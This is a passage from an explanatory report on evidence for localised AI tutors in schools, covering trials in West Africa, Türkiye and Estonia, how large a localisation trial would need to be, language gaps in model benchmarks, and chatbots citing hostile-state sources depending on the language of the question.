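| Nigeria | Microsoft Copilot, for English | First year of senior secondary, six weeks | No extra sessions | 0.23 SD |
| Ghana | Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp | About 1,000 in grades 3–9, eight months | Ordinary maths lessons only | 0.37 SD |
| Sierra Leone | Google's Gemini, for maths | 1,423 in grades 7–8, eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | 0.26 SD |
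| Taiwan | A GPT-4o tutor for programming | 770 in high school, five months | The same tutor, with exercises in a fixed order | 0.15 SD |
| United States | AI hints on a maths practice site | 6,997 in grades 6–8 | The same site without AI hints | No clear overall gain |

The three West African school systems teach mainly in English, and none of the trials included a version in a local language. Nigerian pupils used Copilot in after-school sessions with a teacher, and Ghanaian pupils used Rori for an hour a week on top of their maths lessons. Extra study time may therefore explain part of both gains.

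In Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini in half of their ordinary maths lessons, so extra time is a less likely explanation for the gains. The teachers chose the learning objectives, had pupils work in pairs and led class discussions, and any of these could have contributed. Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google DeepMind (2026) reports 1,763 pupils in 12 schools, while the review reports 1,423. The difference may be pupils who missed a test. If more weak pupils dropped out of one group than the other, the result would be biased.

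The Nigerian gain sounds larger when expressed in time. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, pupils gained 0.31 SD, which the researchers equated to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That implies a normal year there adds only 0.15 to 0.2 SD. In an American study of a maths tutor called Goblins, the research organisation Accelerate equated 0.11 SD to three months of learning. By the Nigerian conversion, it would be more than half a year. Standard deviations aren't perfectly comparable between tests either, but they are safer for comparing trials than months of learning.

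#### When tutors don't help

The wider evidence is mixed. Walker and colleagues found that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but neither use helps consistently. They included randomised trials and studies with carefully chosen comparison groups. Most of the 32 studies they had added since March took place in universities, and many were too small to detect modest effects.

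An AI tutor can also do harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Among groups taking the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities. They may have replaced useful work with conversations with the tutor that taught them less.

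Giving AI to teachers carries a similar risk. In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils, a teaching assistant based on GPT-4o lowered pupils' motivation and did not change average exam scores. Scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been getting below-average results. The teachers mostly used the assistant to write materials, which they hardly revised. A school that localises its worksheets this way should give teachers time to correct them.

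#### Whether the gains last

The Nigerian pupils took their final test without Copilot, so they had learnt something they could use by themselves. But the test came soon after the six weeks ended, so it didn't measure how much they remembered months later. The Ghanaian results cover only the first year of the programme.

Walker and colleagues found no good evidence on long-term gains. In two American studies, the benefit was still there on tests three days to a week later. In a Brazilian study, undergraduates who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied without it. The ChatGPT group had spent less time preparing, 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, so they may have remembered less because they studied less.

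### Has any trial varied the language or the local content?

According to Walker and colleagues' summaries, none of the 52 studies compared the same tool in two languages, or with and without local content. The summaries don't record which language most of the tools used. The trials in Nigeria and Ghana, which aren't among the 52, didn't make either comparison.

Several studies tested tools that were already suited to the places where they were used. In Brazil, for example, about 19,000 public school pupils took part in a trial of AI feedback on their essays. The feedback raised their scores, and adding human markers brought no further gain. The trial shows that an AI tool can help pupils write in Portuguese, but it can't show whether a system built for Brazil works better than a global one, because the comparison group had no AI feedback.

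*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a more suggestive case, the American maths tutor Goblins, which can speak Spanish and six other languages. About 6,000 pupils in Arizona had access to it, and it seemed to reach some who are often hard to engage, including those still learning English. Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects this was partly because pupils could talk to the tutor aloud in several languages. But the 0.11 SD gain is the difference between pupils who used Goblins regularly and similar pupils who used it less or not at all, and the regular users may have been more motivated to begin with.

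A trial with about 1,000 high school pupils in Türkiye comes closest to testing a tutor adapted to the curriculum. Some pupils practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, while others used a version that withheld answers and followed guidance from teachers. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used ordinary GPT-4 did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the adapted version largely avoided this harm.

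The teachers' guidance may have been the important part. Two other trials changed how a tutor taught but added no guidance from local teachers. In one, American college students learned more when GPT-5 explained the answer immediately than when it started with encouragement and hints. In the other, German pupils learned about as much from a standard chatbot as from one that prompted them to use study strategies. Walker and colleagues suggest that the relevance of the added content may matter as well as the teaching style. If so, giving a tutor notes from local teachers could be one of the more valuable kinds of localisation. The Turkish trial can't confirm this because it changed the content and withheld the answers at the same time.

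The Taiwanese trial is a better model for testing localisation. All the pupils had the same tutor for five months, and the researchers changed only how the system chose the next exercise. Choosing exercises to suit each pupil raised scores by 0.15 SD, and beginners gained most. Localisation may well have a similar or smaller effect, since it too would change one part of a working tutor.

### Estonia's trial of the AI Leap app

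The largest trial of a localised tutor is of Estonia's AI Leap app, a version of ChatGPT that asks pupils questions before helping them and normally replies in Estonian. The University of Tartu is running the trial with Stanford and OpenAI. Apolitical reported that findings were due in late 2026, but none on learning had appeared by early December. According to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서*, OpenAI's November report on its work with schools contained no measured learning outcomes.

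Visak, who heads the foundation behind the app, plans to publish interim results in the 2026/27 school year and the main results in 2027/28. OpenAI has committed to sharing the findings publicly. For now, the only figure on learning comes from a spring survey of 182 pupils, who gave the app an average of 3.21 out of 5 for helping them learn better. Such ratings are weak evidence of learning, because in several of the Stanford review's studies, students liked an AI tool but learned no more with it.

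#### Who takes part and what the researchers measure

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial and a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Visak's slides put the number in the study at more than 9,000. The larger figure is close to the number of pupils offered the app, so the smaller one may be the number who agreed to take part in the research.

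Neither OpenAI's announcements nor Visak's slides explain which pupils the researchers randomised or what each group received. A group without access would be hard to find, because the programme included all of Estonia's upper secondary schools from the start. The researchers could instead compare different versions of the app, or encourage only some pupils to use it. Each design would test something different, so readers will need the published protocol to interpret the result.

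The team is using standardised tests and pupils' chat logs, and is tracking motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. OpenAI's measurement system identifies "learning moments" in the chats and scores whether the pupil achieved a goal and how well the app taught. It can follow the same pupil over several months.

These chat scores may help explain why the app works or fails, but they can't show how much it adds to learning, because pupils who don't use the app have no chats to score. A model may also give high scores to conversations that look like good teaching even when the pupil remembers nothing a week later. Scores from users and non-users on the same independent test, taken without AI, would be stronger evidence.

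#### Why the trial may not isolate localisation

If the trial compares pupils who use the whole app with pupils who don't, it can't separate the effect of localisation from the effects of the app's questions and short answers, which could help or annoy pupils in any country. A gain would suggest that the app helps pupils learn, but it wouldn't show that another country needs to localise its tutor. If there is no gain, the Estonian content might still have helped, but pupils could have disliked the questions.

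OpenAI's own research shows that guided questioning doesn't have a predictable effect. OpenAI randomly assigned more than 300 college students to prepare for exams with either ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students instead of just giving answers, or ordinary online resources without AI. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had cut into their study time. The trial had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so even the microeconomics gain might not have come from the guidance.

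In a trial of the AI Leap app, pupils without the app would be a poor "no AI" group, because most Estonian pupils already use commercial tools for schoolwork. Ordinary ChatGPT writes good Estonian, so the AI tools used by the two groups could be about equally good at Estonian. The same trial in a language that global models handle badly might give a very different result.

Low use will make any effect harder to find. In May 2026, about 29% of the pupils invited to use the app did so. Suppose it raises the scores of those users by 0.2 SD and does nothing for the rest. The average gain among all the pupils offered it would be

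0.29 × 0.2 = 0.058 SD

Detecting a difference that small takes about 4,700 pupils in each of two groups, even if researchers can assign pupils individually. The Estonian trial, with slightly more than 9,000 pupils, would be just about large enough to detect the effect of being offered the app, but probably too small to detect the separate effect of localisation.

### A trial that could answer the question

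A trial of localisation needs at least three groups, which researchers call arms. In Odisha, they might look like this.

| Arm | What the pupils use |
|---|---|
| No AI | The textbook and ordinary worksheets, for the same amount of time |
| General tutor | A global model that replies in Odia and gives hints before answers |
| Localised tutor | The same model with the same rule about hints, plus the local textbook, teachers' notes and examples from Odisha |

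Comparing the results of pupils who used the general and localised tutors would measure what the local material adds. If the general tutor replied in English, the trial might only show that ten-year-olds can't read English. To measure the effect of language too, researchers could add a fourth arm with a tutor that replies in English, though this makes sense only for pupils who can read some English.

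A trial comparing a localised tutor with a standard one should keep everything else the same, including the time pupils spend and the help teachers get. The researchers should also use the same version of the model throughout, because an update halfway through could change both tutors. All pupils should take the same test without AI at the end of the trial, and again several months later. The test should include maths and local history, since a textbook from Odisha may help much more with questions about the Raja festival than with fractions.

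#### How many pupils it would take

If researchers assign pupils individually, the number they need in each arm is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference they want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 and 0.84 mean the same as in the earlier calculation for testing a tutor. The 2 is there because chance affects the average score in both arms being compared. For a difference of 0.1 SD,

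*n* = 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 1,568

That is about 1,570 pupils per arm. Because *d* is squared, a difference of 0.2 SD would take only a quarter as many.

Schools usually find it easier to give a whole class the same tutor, but this makes the trial much larger. Classmates share a teacher, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and each extra pupil in a class adds less new information than a pupil from elsewhere. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

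1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of pupils in a class and *r* is the correlation between classmates' scores. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. A class of 25 then provides about as much information as four unrelated pupils. The trial would need 1,568 × 5.8 ≈ 9,100 pupils per arm, or about 364 classes, and three arms would take more than 27,000 pupils.

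Testing pupils before the trial could cut the number of pupils needed by about half, if those earlier scores accounted for half of the variation in final scores, both between classes and within them.

The sample size required helps explain why nobody has run a trial comparing localised and unlocalised systems. To detect a gain of 0.25 SD, similar to the one in Sierra Leone, researchers need about 1,460 pupils per arm if they assign whole classes. Detecting a further 0.1 SD from localisation takes more than six times as many. Even if researchers assigned pupils individually, they couldn't reliably detect a difference below about 0.15 SD by splitting the Sierra Leone study's 1,423 pupils between two arms.

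#### A cheaper design

Researchers could assign whole classes to use AI or not, then randomly give each pupil in the AI classes one of the two tutors. Every AI class would then include pupils using each tutor, so differences between teachers would largely cancel out. About 126 AI classes would supply the 1,570 pupils needed for each tutor. Another 126 classes without AI would bring the total to around 6,300 pupils, enough to detect a localisation effect of 0.1 SD and an overall AI effect of about 0.17 SD.

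The drawback of having both groups in the same class is that pupils talk to each other. If a girl with the general tutor reads the localised explanation on her neighbour's tablet, the difference between the groups shrinks. Teachers might also use the local examples with the whole class. Headphones and separate pupil logins would reduce sharing, and researchers could first try the design in a few classes to see how often it happens.

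AI Leap could test part of the question without building a new app. If it introduced the planned Estonian curricula in stages and chose at random which classes got them first, researchers could compare two versions of the app with the same language and the same kinds of questions. Another 38,000 pupils are due to get the app, which is enough for two groups of 9,100 if most of them use it.

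## Who is served worst, and what can go wrong?

AI models serve people worst when their language has little digital text and they can only afford a small model. On translated exam questions, the best models now do almost as well in Yoruba, a Nigerian language, as in English. But developers publish separate scores for only a few languages, which rarely include India's tribal languages, such as Santali and Gondi. Localising a model for a country's main language may not help pupils who speak a tribal language at home.

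### The gap between languages in 2026

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores for four current Claude models on Global-MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, a broad exam. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English, so at 90% a model gets 90 questions right for every 100 it gets right in English. Anthropic published a similar table for older models in 2025. The table below compares two generations of a large model, Opus, and a small, cheap one, Haiku.

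| Language | Opus 4 | Opus 5.5 | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spanish | 98.0 | 99.3 | 94.6 | 98.1 |
| Hindi | 96.7 | 99.2 | 80.1 | 96.6 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 98.6 | 72.9 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 98.3 | 64.7 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 78.9 | 96.3 | 46.1 | 87.0 |

The gap with English is closing quickly on this kind of test. In Yoruba, it shrank from 21 points to under 4 for Opus and from 54 to 13 for Haiku. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, reaches 98.5% of its English score. The comparison over time is rough because the older scores come from a different translation of MMLU and the newer ones were measured at the highest setting for reasoning before answering.

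Reporting a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score can also make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. Suppose Haiku 5.5 answers 90% of the questions correctly in English. At 87% of that score, it would answer about 78% correctly in Yoruba, so its wrong answers would rise from 10 in 100 to 22. If a school chose Haiku 5.5 because it was the cheapest model, its pupils would get more than twice as many wrong answers in Yoruba as in English.

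Averages hide even more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% across the 42 languages of Global-MMLU. A model could reach that average with 95% in 41 languages and only 53% in the last:

(41 × 95 + 53) / 42 = 94.0

The card also reports an average of 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. The ten include Odia, which is encouraging for most pupils in Odisha, but not Santali, which many people in the state's north speak.

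Other tests show a wider gap. For each of the 26 languages in the GaoYao benchmark, Liu and colleagues took the best score from any of 23 models. These scores were consistently highest in Western European languages and far lower in low-resource languages in South Asia and Africa. The models were from 2025, and most of the tests ran with the reasoning mode off. The benchmark also includes open-ended writing and conversation, which are closer to tutoring than multiple choice. Turning the reasoning mode on helped a small model, Qwen3-14B, with every kind of task, so a school with a small model should probably use it if pupils can wait a little longer.

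Nobody has tested language models in most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Anthropic publishes separate scores for 15, and INCLUDE-2.0, the largest of the exam tests described earlier, covers 91. Liu and colleagues say that covering hundreds more with tests checked by native experts would take a lot of resources. Their team of 20 professionals spent 175 working days adapting two English tests to 19 languages, or about nine days per language. At that rate, another 300 languages would take about 2,800 working days. A large AI company could afford that, though it might struggle to find qualified testers for some languages.

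### Wrong answers about local subjects

A pupil may notice when a model writes her language clumsily, but she is unlikely to notice when it invents a fact about a festival she has just started to study. As models write small languages more fluently, their style gives less warning that the content may be wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested models' knowledge of everyday food, festivals and sports with multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were either normal in another culture or plausible inventions. They also reworded the questions so that models couldn't find the answer by matching keywords. On an existing version of the test, GPT-5-chat and the small Qwen3-8B scored about the same across 16 cultures, at 78.5% and 78.1%. On the new version, they scored 70.4% and 57.3%. Pupils don't phrase questions as a test designer would, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how well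 the models would answer them.

A false answer does less damage if the model admits it is unsure, but Chen and colleagues found that most models are badly overconfident on local questions. Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor and gave more correct and incorrect answers.

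A tutor that gives more right answers may still be worse for some users if it also gives more wrong ones. Suppose one tutor gets 75 of 100 questions about Odisha's history right, gets 20 wrong and declines 5, while another gets 70 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 20. Although the first scores higher, a ten-year-old might be better off with the second, because she can ask her teacher about the questions it declined but may never find out which of the first tutor's answers were false. Showing the textbook passage beside each answer would help with either tutor.

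Safeguards against harmful replies can also be weaker in some languages than in English, so a school should ask its supplier for safety test results in every language its pupils use.

### Answers that change with the language

A chatbot may rely on different sources for contested history and politics depending on the language of the question. The best evidence comes from a November 2026 study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which Propastop, an Estonian website that tracks propaganda, summarises in *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026).

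The researchers asked Claude, Gemini, Google AI and OpenAI's search service 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English. The questions covered Latvia's parliamentary election as well as history, security and minority rights. Over ten weeks they collected 18,263 answers, about 28 for each combination of question, language and service. They counted how many answers cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced.

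| Language of the question | Owned or influenced by a hostile state (%) | Directly owned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6 | 17.8 |
| English | 9.8 | 6.6 |
| Latvian | 4 | 1.4 |

The wider count depends on the researchers' judgement. They classed bb.lv, the outlet that the services cited most often, as hostile because they found that it followed Kremlin narratives, although it operates in Latvia. But the relative difference between Russian and Latvian is even larger in the narrower count. Hostile sources appeared most often in answers about history, language policy and minority rights, and in up to 80% of answers on whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers.

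An answer that cites such a source can still be true, and most answers to factual questions were accurate. Claude, for example, used Russia's election commission to describe how Latvians vote, although Latvian official sources have the same information. The danger is that pupils can't tell whose account they are reading. Only 5.4% of answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

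#### Why Russian stands out

This doesn't seem to be a general problem with minority languages. In a similar study of Sweden's election, hostile sources appeared in 20.9% of answers in Russian, but in only 0.1% of those in Swedish and fewer than 1% of those in Arabic or Somali. Russia has spent decades building Russian-language media for people abroad, and chatbots now draw on it.

Companies' choices also affect how often chatbots cite hostile sources. In Latvia, Gemini cited such sources in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers, and OpenAI's service did so in 16.8%. Shortly before the election, Claude almost stopped citing the Russian state outlets Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, possibly because Anthropic had changed a filter. If so, companies can reduce the problem without retraining their models.

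*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found little evidence that Russia can influence AI models by flooding the web with articles, as some researchers fear it is trying to do. In its tests, 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning. However, the tests used claims already known to be Russian disinformation, which may have made the models more cautious than ordinary questions about an election would. In Latvia, the Pravda network, which publishes enormous numbers of articles of this kind, accounted for only 1% of the references to hostile sources.

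#### A test of the models without web search

The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Estonian Language Institute tested how well 60 models resist propaganda when they can't search the web. The institute gave the models 75 questions in three languages, covering 14 Russian propaganda narratives. Some questions were neutral, while others were biased or manipulative. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning that the answer repeated Russian talking points, and experts from Propastop validated the scoring.

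Anthropic's models scored highest, led by Claude Fable 5 with 95.2 overall. The judge was also a Claude model, which could have favoured them, though the experts' check makes a large bias less likely. Mistral's models finished in the bottom third. Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the institute judged all four likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers. A ministry therefore can't assume that a European model will be safer on European history. BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian news report on the study, says that propaganda-style questions can still steer many AI systems.

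The results also show why a school needs to test the finished app as well as the model. In tests without web search, Claude models resisted propaganda best, but in the Latvian study, which used search, Claude cited hostile sources in 41.4% of its Russian answers. The studies may have used different versions of Claude, and citing a source isn't the same as repeating its claims. Still, a good score without search doesn't guarantee good sources with it. For history lessons, a school could limit searches to the textbook and sources its teachers have approved.

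#### Models built to follow one government

A regional model can make the problem worse if its developer follows the government's line. An author in the Kyiv Independent describes testing six models on seven well-documented facts about Russia's war in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice, the assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, often endorsed Kremlin claims, for example that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged.

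Russia also plans to introduce a "sovereign" AI system for pupils before the end of this school year. The Moscow Times' *«Такой нет в мире». В России для школ готовят «суверенную» нейросеть* (2026) quotes the education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, who promises a protected network that is safe for children. The newspaper's headline says it will come with censorship and propaganda. Pupils aren't using the system yet, so its answers can't be judged. But it could be very well localised, writing fluent Russian and following the national curriculum closely, and still teach pupils a false account of the war.

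### Pupils whom localisation leaves out

Improving a model in the majority language can widen the gap between pupils who speak that language and those who don't. Suppose that 80% of the pupils in a district of Odisha speak Odia at home and 20% speak Santali. An AI tutor gives good answers to 60% of questions in Odia and 30% in Santali. After more training on Odia text, it gives good answers to 80% in Odia but still only 30% in Santali. The district average rises from 54% to 70%, so the project looks like a success, but the gap between the two groups has grown from 30 points to 50.

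Speakers of a dialect may be better served, because some of what a model learns from the standard language carries over. Latxa, for instance, outperformed Llama in the western dialect of Basque. Santali, though, belongs to a different language family from Odia, so training on Odia would probably help it much less, and could even weaken the model's already limited Santali. Santali pupils would also still cost the most to serve, since their language needs so many more tokens.

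#### Russian-speaking pupils in Estonia

Estonia is switching its Russian-language schools to teaching in Estonian. Birute Klaas-Lang, a professor at the University of Tartu, and her colleagues spent two years studying how parents, most of them Russian-speaking, saw the change. The Baltic Times' *Study* (2026) reports that parents everywhere worried about the pace of the reform, their children's workload and the quality of education. Parents of children in kindergarten or the first two grades became calmer over time. But parents of children in grades 4 and 5 still described serious problems, especially in Narva, a city on the Russian border where pupils have few Estonian-speaking children to talk to.

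Parents asked for assistant teachers, help with learning and after-school programmes, but schools lacked the money and specialists. An AI tutor might provide some of that help, but there is no direct evidence that it would, because the study didn't look at AI and the AI Leap app is for older pupils.

The app's rule of replying in Estonian, except in language lessons, could help or harm these pupils. A girl in Narva would get practice in Estonian that she can't get outside school. But if she doesn't understand the Estonian explanation of a chemical reaction, better Estonian from the model won't help her much, though a short explanation of the difficult terms in Russian might. If the rule pushes her to ask an ordinary chatbot in Russian instead, and she does the same for history homework, the Latvian results suggest that she is more likely to get sources linked to the Russian state, which the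 programme's organisers want pupils to avoid.

Parents in Tartu and Lasnamäe, a district of Tallinn, also worried that their children would lose their Russian language and identity. A tutor that fits Estonian culture better may not feel more local to these families.

#### India's tribal languages

India's 2011 census counted about 104.5 million people in officially recognised tribal groups, or 8.6% of the population. In September 2025, the Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched Adi Vaani, a translation platform intended to serve their languages directly. A group of universities and state research institutes led by the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi built it. IANS's *AI-powered 'Adi Vaani' bridging digital divide for tribal communities* (2026), based on a government factsheet, describes its progress.

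The platform began with Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. It now translates text in nine tribal languages and is working on 13 in total. It also translates speech, reads text from images, adds subtitles to videos and offers more than 300 primers for people learning the languages. Native speakers contribute words, sentences and recordings, and language experts check them before the developers use them for training.

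The goal is about 100,000 sentence pairs and 100 hours of speech for each language. By 15 October 2026, state institutes had contributed about 1.39 million sentences in ten languages and 300 hours of speech. That averages 139,000 sentences per language, which looks like enough, but some languages may have far fewer and some sentences may lack translations. Speech is well short of the goal, at about 30 hours per language if the recordings cover the same ten languages. This shortage of speech matters for young children and for pupils who speak a tribal language but have learnt to read only in Odia or Hindi.

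Even 100,000 sentences is very little text for training a language model. At the earlier average of 26 tokens per English sentence, it is equivalent to 2.6 million tokens of English. Northern Sámi, one of the smallest languages in the experiments on further training, had 75 million tokens. Sentence pairs can train a translator, but a tutor that reasons in Santali would need much more text. For now, the realistic option is to translate pupils' questions and the model's answers, with the risks described earlier.

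Adi Vaani has about 6,500 monthly users, or roughly one for every 16,000 people in India's tribal groups. Use is clearly still tiny, even considering that the project is young, that many people in these groups speak other languages, and that not everyone needs a translator every month. These figures don't measure how accurate the translations are. Before a school relies on the tool, a Santali-speaking teacher should check some translated lessons, starting with maths, where one wrong word can change the answer.

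### What Estonia's risk assessment recommends

The AI Leap Foundation commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to study what could go wrong with its programme and app. Margit Sutrop, a philosopher who heads the centre, and Katrin Laas-Mikko, an AI ethics specialist, led the work from 22 January to 30 June 2026. The team studied documents and the app, interviewed key people in the programme and assessed the causes and consequences of each risk. TI-Hüpe lists the 12 risks in three groups.

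| Area | Risks |
|---|---|
| Education | The app supports national educational goals poorly; it undermines honest assessment; it weakens the bond between teacher and pupil; it tires teachers with constant change; schools can't meet their legal duties |
| Society | The app fits Estonian language and culture poorly; it spreads values that conflict with those of the Estonian state; pupils treat AI as human and withdraw from people |
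| Technology and management | Data leaks; rising prices; interruptions to the service; a home-built replacement that is worse or less secure |

The AI Leap app could weaken Estonian language and culture over time if it doesn't draw enough on the curriculum, Estonian learning materials and local context. A second risk, which the team calls value drift, comes from a foreign company controlling the app. The propaganda tests show that such drift could happen, since models differ widely in how they handle questions about Russia, but they don't show that it has happened in this app.

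The assessment describes these harms as possible and doesn't predict that they will occur. Its central conclusion is that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals guide the technology. It recommends judging the app by whether it supports deep learning, pupils' all-round development and teachers' professionalism. It also recommends regularly reassessing the risks and countermeasures, because the technology changes fast.

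Some countermeasures are already in place. *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026), an AI Leap press release, mentions teacher training, materials for each subject and support for groups of teachers who learn together within a school. It also mentions the app's teaching principles and the Estonian Language Institute's checks, both described earlier.

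None of these measures has yet been shown to prevent the harm it addresses. The app trial has no results on learning yet. The Turkish maths trial is the most encouraging precedent for using teachers' guidance, but it didn't test the guidance separately, and it didn't cover culture or values.

Tests by the language institute, Eesti Keele Instituut, have at least shown differences between models. The institute publishes every model's scores and release date as open data, so anyone can check whether a new version does worse than the last. But to fix a fault, the ministry would still have to rewrite the app's instructions, switch to another supplier or persuade OpenAI to make a change.

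None of the 12 risks is specifically about pupils who speak another language at home, although the press release calls for regular checks on equality in education. AI Leap could start by testing its own app in Estonian and Russian with the institute's 75 propaganda questions and a set of ordinary homework questions, and publishing the results by language.
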